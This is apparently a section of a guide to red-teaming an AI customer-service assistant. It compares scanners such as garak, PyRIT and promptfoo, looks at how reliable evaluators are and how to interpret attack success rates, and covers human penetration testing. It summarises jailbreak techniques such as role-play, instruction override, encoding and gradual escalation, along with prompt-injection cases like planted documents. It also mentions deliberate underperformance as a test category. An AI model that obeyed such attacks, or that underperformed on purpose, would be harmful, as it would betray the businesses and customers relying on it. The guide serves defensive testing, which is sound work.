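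The simplest detectors look for particular words. One well-known family of jailbreaks tells the model to play a character who can do anything, and garak's detector for it looks for phrases models tend to use once they accept the role. Other detectors use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise something such as abusive text. A third kind looks up facts. For example, garak can check whether a software package that a model recommends exists, because an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it.

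Most attack prompts use one or more of a fairly small number of techniques:

- **Role-play.** The prompt asks the model to speak as a character to whom the usual rules do not apply.
- **Overriding instructions.** The text claims to replace the developer's instructions.
- **Disguise.** The attacker encodes the request or writes it in invisible characters, so that a filter misses it but the model can still read it.
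- **Computed strings.** A program searches for a sequence of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. A string found on one model sometimes works on others.
- **Gradual escalation.** A conversation begins with harmless requests and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps.

An attacker can use any of these techniques for many purposes, for example using the same role-play to seek a false refund or another customer's address. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer kind of scan, still experimental in July 2026, that keeps the technique separate from the behaviour it is meant to produce. The scan is also meant to start by asking for the behaviour directly, without an attack. If the assistant refunds a two-year-old kettle for a customer who simply asks, getting the same refund with a jailbreak is little evidence that the jailbreak works. The retailer probably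 needs to rewrite its refund rules before it addresses role-play attacks.

### How PyRIT, Giskard and promptfoo differ

PyRIT is an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the company's red team used the toolkit to move from fully manual probing to probing with automated support. In its best-known method, an attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and an evaluator model checks whether the attack has reached its goal. If it hasn't, the attacker model writes a new message based on the reply.

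PyRIT now also has a scanner, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes. Each scenario combines attacks, data and scoring for a subject such as jailbreaks, leakage or scams, and engineers can run it with a single command. PyRIT still requires more of its users than garak does. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* describes PyRIT as a toolkit for red-team operators, who need security expertise to choose the goals, targets and scoring.

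Giskard, from a company of the same name, starts with a description of the product. In the version that Brokman and colleagues tested in 2024, many of the tests used one model to write requirements for the product and another to write prompts intended to break them. For the retailer, one requirement might be that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid. The evaluator also received the requirements, so it could detect failures that matter only to this retailer. In the current version, Giskard's scan produces an ordinary set of tests that engineers can keep, and a companion library lets them write tests by hand.

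Promptfoo has plugins, which generate hostile requests for a given kind of weakness, and strategies, which determine how those requests are delivered. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the tool uses the user's description of the system's purpose to guide the attacks. It can also operate an application through a web browser, as a customer would. Promptfoo's *Architecture* explains that the user's copy of the program requests attacks from the company's cloud service, so the retailer should check what information about its assistant the program would send out.

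OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* (2026) reported, and said it would continue the open-source project. The tool's default grader is also an OpenAI model, although users can choose another. If the assistant's model came from OpenAI too, the retailer might prefer a grader from a different company, in case the two models miss the same problems.

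| Tool | Main source of attacks | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Ready-made probes, some of which adapt during the scan | A broad survey of known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Scenarios, or attacks that testers assemble from parts | Security testers who want to design their own attacks |
| Giskard | A description of the product | Testing the product's own rules and keeping the tests |
| promptfoo | Plugins guided by a description of the product's purpose | Testing a complete application |

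These differences have shrunk. garak now has adaptive probes, and PyRIT includes encoding tests inspired by garak. The tools change so quickly that a comparison from 2024 is a poor basis for choosing one today.

### Fixed attacks or generated ones

With a fixed list, engineers can send exactly the same prompts next month, so they know that any change in the success rate did not come from different attacks. A fixed list also costs little to run, and a person can read it to see what it covers. However, it contains only attacks somebody has already thought of.

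In a generated attack, a model writes new prompts for the product and may adjust them after each reply. An early example in garak used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Derczynski and colleagues trained it on conversations in which people had got other models to misbehave, then had it talk to seven target models. It drew toxic replies from all of them, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

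Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared a more elaborate method with several alternatives on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The method starts with known attacks in six categories, and a language model writes new prompts for each category. The program then repeatedly changes the prompts by replacing words, rearranging sentences, altering the context or strengthening the attack. It keeps changed prompts that get a worse response from the target or add something new, and drops near-duplicates.

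The researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. The objective is to maximise the total vulnerability score across all prompts and categories, with more weight on the categories that matter most. The program has a maximum number of prompts and must meet minimum levels of diversity and coverage. Coverage is the share of the six categories in which at least one prompt scored above a set threshold. Without these minimums, a program could get a high total from a hundred versions of one jailbreak.

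Each method had the same budget of queries to the target:

| Method | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Manual testing by experts | 12 |
| Attacks from templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 47 |

The 47 included 21 that the researchers rated high severity and 12 new attack patterns. This is fairly good evidence that an adaptive search can find failures that templates miss. It is weaker evidence about how the search compares with human experts, because giving both the same number of queries is an odd way to compare them. An expert might think for an hour between prompts, while the program can send thousands. The study also covers only one target model, and some of its categories, such as deliberate underperformance, have little to do with customer service.

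Generated attacks are not always stronger than fixed ones. In Brokman and colleagues' tests, the tools that used fixed attacks reported higher success rates than those that generated new ones, although evaluator errors make the comparison uncertain. The quality of the attacking model and of the search probably matters more than whether the prompts are new.

The retailer should use both a fixed list of attacks to compare versions and generated attacks to search for new problems. When a generated attack succeeds, the engineers can add it to the fixed list. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, part of the guide to a toolkit for building AI agents, advises developers to keep successful attacks as regression tests.

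### One message or a conversation

Single-message attacks require few resources and are easy to repeat, but a conversation of several messages is closer to what a determined customer would do. The customer might ask about the returns policy, describe a problem with an order, dispute the assistant's reading of the rules, and only then ask for a refund. An assistant that refuses the refund request on its own may grant it after the other three messages.

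A ten-message conversation can take 30 model calls, ten each for the attacker, the target and the evaluator, while a fixed prompt graded by a model takes two. Conversations are also hard to repeat exactly, because the attacker's messages depend on the target's earlier replies. Engineers can save the attacker's messages and replay them in order, but the later ones may no longer make sense if the target answers differently.

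Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* recommends one adaptive strategy for single messages and another for conversations, and describes these two as enough for most users. The conversational strategy stores what it learns throughout the scan, so lessons from pursuing one goal can help with the next. This improves the attack, but it also means that the order of the tests can affect their results.

### The bare model or the whole application

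A scanner can send prompts directly to the hosted model or to the assistant, where the application adds the system prompt and search results. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* offers a similar choice between a bare model and a model with guardrails, which are filters or rules that block some inputs or outputs.

Testing the whole application matters more, because customers never use the bare model. The bare model also lacks the retailer's refund rules, so scanning it can't show whether the assistant breaks them. But scanning the bare model helps the retailer choose between providers and explain changes in the assistant's results. Suppose a set of jailbreaks works 20% of the time on the bare model and 3% of the time on the assistant. The application is apparently stopping most of the jailbreaks that work on the bare model. If the assistant's rate later rises to 10%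 while the bare model's stays at 20%, the engineers should look first at their own prompt and filters.

A low attack success rate for the application can also hide how much the application depends on a single filter. If an attacker gets past that filter, attacks succeed at the model's own rate of 20%.

### A quick subset or a full scan

According to garak's guide to faster runs, a default scan can involve 80,000 or more requests. If each took two seconds, sending them one at a time would take about 44 hours. The guide recommends running 32 attempts at once against a hosted model, which could in theory cut this to under an hour and a half. Even so, few teams would want to wait that long, or pay for that many replies, every time they reword a sentence in the system prompt.

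For small changes, engineers can run a subset of garak's probes, which its developers have ranked by importance to help with this. They generally put attacks that could lead to the exploitation of other software in the top group. Encoding tricks go in a lower group because their importance depends on the product. Merely offensive content also counts for less, since it is not a security failure. The retailer should adjust the ranking for its own product, where the refund tool is the most valuable target.

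Engineers can also save time by repeating each prompt less often, but they will miss more. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in garak's default five tries, but only a 19% chance in two, the minimum garak's guide advises. A quick run may catch a large mistake, such as an engineer accidentally deleting the refund rules, but it will often miss a small increase in risk. The retailer should run the full scan before a release and whenever it learns that the provider has changed the model.

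### A scan of the customer-service assistant

The engineers first need a test copy of the assistant with invented customers and a refund tool that records requests without paying anyone. They should also ask the model provider whether it allows this kind of testing, because thousands of hostile prompts may look like a real attack.

Next, they choose what to test. garak can check whether a model will write malware or recommend software that does not exist, but the assistant has no reason to do either, so those probes can wait. A reasonable first plan might be:

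| Category | The attack succeeds if | Prompts | Repeats | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | The assistant requests a refund that the rules forbid | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Planted documents | The assistant follows an instruction hidden in a document | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Customer data | The reply contains another customer's details | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| System prompt | The reply contains a marker phrase from the test copy's prompt | 60 | 5 | 300 |
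| Unsafe output | The reply contains a script | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| General jailbreaks | The reply breaks the retailer's content rules | 150 | 2 | 300 |

That is 500 prompts and 3,700 requests. Planted documents get the most repeats, followed by false refunds and customer data. Even a rare success in these categories could do serious harm, and more repeats help the engineers measure how often a particular failure occurs. General jailbreaks get many prompts and few repeats, because the aim is to find out whether any of a wide range of known attacks still works.

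They then add 40 conversations of up to ten messages, each run five times, for at most 2,000 more requests. They also send 60 ordinary refund requests five times each, which adds 300. These show whether the assistant does well on the attacks simply by refusing every refund. The total is at most 6,000 requests, which would take about 50 minutes if each takes five seconds and the engineers send ten at a time.

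When testing refunds, the engineers should check the test tool's record as well as the assistant's reply. The assistant may say it has issued a refund without calling the tool, or call the tool without telling the customer.

For each attempt, the scan should record the exact text sent, the full reply, the documents that the search returned, any tool request and the evaluator's label. For the scan as a whole, the engineers should save:

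- the date, and a copy of the assistant's inventory as it stood on that date;
- the versions of the scanner, the attacking model and the evaluator;
- the random seed, which makes the scanner's own random choices repeatable but may not affect the hosted model.

They should keep these records in a form that does not depend on the scanner. When PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026, users had to convert results stored with earlier versions, according to Rubinlake. The records also need protection, because they contain working attacks on the product.

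Errors need their own category in the scan results. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected many of the toxic prompts. If the retailer's provider rejects a prompt this way, the engineers can reasonably count it as a successful defence, provided the live assistant has the same filter. But a request that timed out provides no evidence either way, and counting it as a pass would make the assistant look safer than it is.

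### What a scan can miss

Published attack lists become less useful with age. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, and the prompts may also enter the training data because they are on the web. Models' scores on the list then keep improving, while fewer of its prompts resemble what attackers now do. Derczynski and colleagues call this dataset rot. It affected their own attack generator, because they had trained it on public conversations that other developers had already used to teach models what to avoid.

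If the assistant resists 99% of the attacks on an old list, the retailer cannot tell from that alone whether the model resists this kind of attack in general or has only learned those particular prompts. The engineers can reword some of the attacks and see whether the result holds. They can also keep a private set of prompts, though the model's provider will see those prompts each time the engineers run them.

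Ready-made probes also don't test the retailer's own rules. If refunds over £100 need a supervisor's approval, a general scanner would send no prompts about that limit, and its detectors would not flag an unapproved £150 refund as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues similarly argue that a model has no failure mode if nobody has set a policy for it. The retailer has to write tests for its rules itself or describe the rules to a tool that generates tests. In garak, an engineer would write a new probe and state its goal, such as getting a large refund without approval.

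Scanners can also miss failures in some languages. garak's probes were only in English in 2024. The tool can now translate its prompts, but a retailer with French customers should also check that garak's detectors recognise a failure in French.

The most serious problem with a fixed list of prompts is that testing with it underestimates what an adaptive attacker could achieve. A scanner goes on to the next prompt after a refusal, whereas a person works out what caused the refusal and tries something else. The success rate from a fixed list is therefore closer to a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve than to an estimate of it.

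Adaptive scans reduce this problem, but engineers have to read their results differently. Promptfoo's attack loop stops when it finds a vulnerability or reaches a maximum number of attempts. If it reaches 12 of 40 goals with a limit of ten attempts each, the result is 30%. This is the share of goals reached within ten attempts, so it could be higher with a limit of 50, and it is not comparable with a scan in which 30% of single prompts succeeded. The result also depends on the attacking model. If the retailer switches to a better one, the scan may find more vulnerabilities even though the assistant has not changed.

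## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and what the score means

A behavioural scan ends with an attack success rate (ASR), such as 12% for false refunds. If the scanner sends n attack prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and gets the replies y₁ to yₙ, the formula is

ASR = [E(x₁, y₁) + E(x₂, y₂) + … + E(xₙ, yₙ)] ÷ n

Here E is the evaluator, which returns 1 if it labels an attack successful and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the model's replies and E, so changing E can change the ASR even if the replies stay the same.

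An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. One method translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. A keyword rule that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave this method a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

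### Rules, models and people

Rules, such as a search for particular words, cost almost nothing to run and give the same label every time. They work well when a successful attack leaves a definite trace, as a false refund does in the refund tool's record. For the scan planned earlier, the retailer might start with these evaluators:

| Category | Evaluator | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False refunds | Rule that compares the tool's record with the test order | Misses a refund that the assistant promises but never requests |
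| Planted documents | Rule on the tool's record, plus a model that reads the reply | The model confuses quoting a hidden instruction with following it |
| Customer data | Search for the invented customers' details | Misses details that the reply translates or reformats |
| System prompt | Search for the marker phrase | Misses a paraphrase of the prompt |
| Unsafe output | Search for scripts | Flags a script that the web page would show as harmless text |
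| General jailbreaks | Model with the retailer's content rules | Mislabels borderline replies |

Rules do badly when success depends on what a reply means. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand in 2024 to check the evaluators of four scanners, and found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One rule counted a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the reply was an offer to write unethical content. Another missed a jailbreak because the reply began with "ANTI-DAN" without the colon that the rule required.

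A model judge, a language model used as the evaluator, can avoid mistakes like these but makes others. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a judge identified harmful advice in a reply but still passed the reply because another part of it contained a refusal. In another, a model invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, and the judge then failed a good refusal for not offering one.

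Evaluators also differ in what they count as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. A human labeller found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human labeller counted as successes.

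Some of this disagreement comes from confusing whether the model did what the attacker asked with whether the result could do harm. One of the Llama models, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two treated it as parody. The retailer has the same choice if the assistant tells a customer that a refund is approved but never calls the refund tool. No money has moved, but the customer has a written promise. The engineers should decide whether this counts as a successful attack before they run the scan.

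The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the cutoff for success. One of Wan and colleagues' judges scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set, which its own developers had built, and on 95.2% of the second, which others had built. JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5% on the second set. A judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 78% on that set, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes. Of the replies that JailbreakBench flagged as successes, only 64.7% were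 real ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was much gloomier, finding that judges did only slightly better than chance on average when attacks, target models and subjects varied. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because people in this one labeled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The result is therefore a fair warning about a scanner's hit log, which also holds only flagged replies, but it doesn't describe all the replies in a scan.

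Human labels are the usual standard for checking rules and judges, but people are slow and not entirely consistent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator later relabelled 124 replies and gave 93% of them the same label as before. If that annotator was right, the study's automatic grader found only 69% of the successful attacks, so it made the attacks look weaker than they were.

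Labellers also need to know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. For the retailer, someone who handles refunds every day is probably a better judge of a doubtful refund than a security engineer.

### Replacing a scanner's evaluators

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of evaluator affects garak's results. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category, repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 replies. The evaluators then labelled the same replies, so any difference in labels came from the evaluators.

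The researchers first compared garak's default evaluators, most of which are rule-based, with a judge based on the language model Grok-4.1. They flagged a category as unstable if the evaluators and the judge labeled more than 5% of the replies differently. Of the 25 categories, 22 were unstable, and in six of those the labels differed for more than half of the replies.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is wrong. The researchers therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels, and treated its answers as the reference. Against that reference, the default evaluators were right 72% of the time and the Grok-4.1 judge 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences between categories:

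| Attack category | Accuracy of default evaluator | Accuracy of Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |

The default evaluators did better in the last four, although the difference in ANSI Escape is negligible. AV Spam Scanning tests whether a model will print strings that antivirus programs and spam filters recognise, and a rule is well suited to finding an exact string. Random guessing would score much higher than the 2.0% for Misleading, so ordinary mistakes can't explain that figure. The default evaluator in that category probably uses a different definition of success from GPT-5.2's.

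Adding more judges didn't help. A majority vote of three models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

Erez and colleagues also calculated what better labels would cost. The scan itself cost a little under $15. They replaced garak's default evaluators with the Grok-4.1 judge one category at a time, starting where the judge improved accuracy most:

| Default evaluators replaced | Accuracy | Extra cost per scan |
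|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | $0 |
| The first few | 81.9% | $0.15 |
| The next group as well | 88.6% | $1.66 |
| All | 89.3% | $5.25 |

Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 evaluators were replaced, slightly higher than when all of them were. That peak is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the same replies to choose the replacement order and to measure accuracy. The gains from the first few replacements are more useful to the retailer than the exact number 17.

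The study's main weakness is that its reference was a language model. If GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's accuracy would look better than it was. The first author checked the reference by labelling 200 replies by hand, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a success where the author saw a failure. About eight replies in each of the 25 categories is too few to show whether the reference is reliable in any one of them. A 17-point gap between the default evaluators and the judge is probably real, but a different reference could easily change the ranking in a category where they differ by two or three points.

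The retailer can use the same approach on a smaller scale. Its engineers can run two evaluators on the saved replies, read the replies that got different labels, and replace an evaluator only where it does badly. They should also read some replies that got the same label, because both evaluators may be wrong. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes published accuracy figures for many but not all of the tool's detectors, and these are a good place to start.

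### How much a single score can show

Suppose 100 attempts to get a false refund all fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

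This calculation also assumes that the evaluator never misses a success. If it finds only 90% of them, the limit rises to about 3.3%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often the weakest. The retailer's plan sends 100 false-refund prompts ten times each. If all 1,000 attempts fail, dividing 3 by 1,000 gives a limit of 0.3%. But a model may respond to the same wording in much the same way every time, so the repeats may add little information. In that case, the engineers have effectively tested 100 wordings, and as many as 3% of similar wordings could still work. The calculation gives no limit for attacks that don't resemble the tested prompts.

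When some attacks succeed, the engineers can calculate a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result. Twelve successes in 100 independent attempts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%, and 120 in 1,000 give about 10% to 14%. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner calculates intervals by default when it has at least 30 results. It adjusts for detector errors if they have been measured, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect.

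An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This assumes that the tries are independent, that the chance stays at 1%, and that nobody blocks the attacker before the 100th try.

It also assumes that the 1% applies to each prompt and isn't an average over very different ones. If one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%. An attacker who picks a wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, but one who tries all 100 is certain to succeed. garak now reports hit@k, which estimates the share of prompts that would succeed at least once in k tries. If five prompts each work once in five tries, the ordinary success rate is 20% but hit@5 is 100%.

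Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Their model judge had counted no successes when Llama 2 answered each request once. With 100 answers per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. The keyword rule counted at least one for every request, and an informal check by hand found at least one for about 42%. Much of the increase therefore seems real, but the keyword rule greatly exaggerated it.

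Repeating an attack also gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of 50 failures. A scan that allows 50 tries per goal could then report an ASR of about 40% for a model that resisted every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such mistakes inflate the results of Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 variations of each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

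Engineers can correct a score for the evaluator's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator labels correctly, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels correctly. The observed rate combines the successes it finds with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

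Solving for the true rate gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which statisticians have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scanner reports a 12% attack success rate, and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2%. In a scan of 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would flag 120 replies. About 74 of these would be real successes and 46 would be false alarms, and the evaluator would miss another eight successes.

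The two accuracy figures have to come from replies labelled by people, and the correction assumes those labels are right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the labelled sample is independent of the scan. Most importantly, the evaluator has to make mistakes at the same rates in both, so figures from English jailbreaks may not apply to French refund requests.

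The correction is unreliable when success rates are low. Suppose the engineers measured specificity on 100 failed attacks and the evaluator labelled 95 of them correctly. With a sample that small, the true specificity could reasonably be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, which puts the corrected rate anywhere from 1% to 11%. If the scanner had reported 3% instead of 12%, the formula would give a negative rate, meaning that false alarms alone could explain the score. The formula is also unstable when the evaluator is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For rare but serious failures, the retailer would do better to have a person read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

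### Why scores from different scans aren't comparable

Suppose one supplier advertises an ASR of 3% for its assistant and another advertises 9%. The retailer can't conclude that the first is safer unless it knows how both suppliers got their figures.

Attacks being compared may have had different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study had generated 392 replies per goal for its own attack and used the most promising one, but only one reply per goal for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes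 replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded.

Changing how many replies an attack may use can reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with one reply per goal. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, which may explain part of the reversal.

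Prompt sets also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack, which mostly shows that many of them were harmless. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even with the same goals, the result depends on which variant of an attack the tester chose.

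Using the same evaluator for both products helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. Because the evaluator makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

Wan and colleagues found a real case of this. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave an attack success rate of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, while the human labels showed little difference between them. The classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labeller did not count as successes, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Another evaluator gave Llama 2 the higher rate, though that difference could have been due to chance.

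garak also gives relative scores, which compare a model with a group of recently tested ones. garak's documentation warns that frequent changes to this group make runs hard to compare. A relative score can therefore change even if the product and the attacks stay the same.

### What a report must state

There is no settled format for reporting these scores. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests of language models, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". For a reader to interpret an ASR, the report needs to state at least:

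- **The target:** the product version, the model's exact name, the settings, the date, and whether the scanner tested the bare model or the whole application.
- **The definition of success:** what the reply or the tool had to do, and the cutoff if the evaluator used a scale.
- **The attacks:** the prompt set and its version, or the model and instructions that generated the prompts.
- **The attempts:** how many tries each goal received, when the scanner stopped, and whether the percentage counts replies or goals.
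- **The evaluator:** its version and instructions, its sensitivity and specificity, and who labelled the replies used to measure them.
- **The counts:** the number of successes, failures and errors, with a confidence interval and the method used to calculate it.
- **The baseline:** how often the same requests succeeded without an attack, with the same number of tries.

If an attack used a judge's scores to improve its prompts, testers should report whether the same judge also produced the final labels. Prompts improved this way can exploit the judge's mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate evaluator for the final result where possible.

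In its entry for general jailbreaks, the retailer might report that the model judge flagged 18 of 150 prompts at least once in two tries (12%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 18%). It might add that a staff member read the flagged replies and confirmed successful attacks for 13 of the 18 prompts.

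## Testing by people: penetration tests, red teams and independent testers

Scanners can measure how often known kinds of attack work on the retailer's assistant. But defences that stop a fixed set of attacks can fail against people who adapt, so the retailer also needs people who will use the assistant in ways its engineers never considered and notice when something looks wrong.

### What people find that scanners miss

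In a business-logic flaw, each step is a normal use of the software, but the result breaks one of the organisation's own rules. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Ordinary users could create access tokens for their own accounts. Graylog checked that a user had permission to create tokens, but not whose account the token was for, so a user could request one in an administrator's name and gain the administrator's powers. As with LiteLLM's permission errors, the server's reply gave no sign that anything was wrong.

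People can also combine weaknesses that seem minor on their own. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's account of its own testing, describes a three-step attack in which the testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They first got an application to reveal the names of its internal functions by prompting it in a language with little training data. They then planted instructions in outside content to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them private user data.

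Other failures have no test because nobody has defined them yet. Microsoft's team connected a new model to speech software to find out whether it could run telephone scams. The team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm. At the retailer, a tester might ask how to clean a kettle with a frayed cable and find that the assistant gives cleaning instructions without mentioning the cable. That conversation contains no attack, so a scanner would not be set up to try it.

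### Penetration tests and red teaming

A penetration test covers a fixed set of systems. The testers look for flaws an attacker could exploit, such as a gateway that accepts its default access key, and usually prove each one by exploiting it. Red teaming is a more open search for harmful behaviour. The testers might set out to get a false refund by any route, including one in which every component works as designed.

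People use the term "red teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company that sells the retailer "AI red teaming" might have experts study the refund process for a week, or just run a scanner and forward the results. The retailer should ask which service it will get before it pays.

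An AI assistant needs both red teaming and penetration testing. A red team that only chats with the assistant will miss an outdated component, and a penetration tester who examines only the website may never test how the assistant handles a refund request. Microsoft's testers found a serious flaw in an AI video application by sending it a malicious video file. The cause was an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program, not the model.

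### An engagement, from scope to test case

**Scope and rules.** The retailer first writes down what the testers may attack and what they must not do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The rules excluded other organisations' systems and banned anything that could interrupt a service, destroy data, lock accounts or trick staff. Someone watched the AI agents at all times and could stop them. The retailer can avoid much of the risk of disruption or damage by giving the testers the test copy it uses for scans. The testers may not attack the model provider's servers, but they will send prompts to the model with the provider's permission.

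The wording of red-team instructions can also affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and gave them to one attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. Human testers may respond differently, but the retailer should still keep the exact instructions with the results.

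**Access.** Testers can start with only what a customer sees, or the retailer can also give them the source code, system prompt and logs. Starting with the customer's view is more realistic, but testers with fuller access usually find more in the same time. When Yang and colleagues had six AI systems search for business-logic flaws, the systems found 11% of the flaws from the running application alone and 18% when they could also read the code. The retailer should normally share the code, since a real attacker may have months to discover what the testers must learn in days.

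A **threat model** describes who might attack, what access they have and what they want. Natanzi and Tang distinguish, among others, a user who can only send prompts, an attacker who adapts over many queries, someone who controls a document that the product will read, and an insider. Microsoft's team starts with the possible harm and works backwards to what could cause it. The retailer might choose two harms, lost money and leaked addresses, and ask the testers to play a dishonest customer and a careless support employee.

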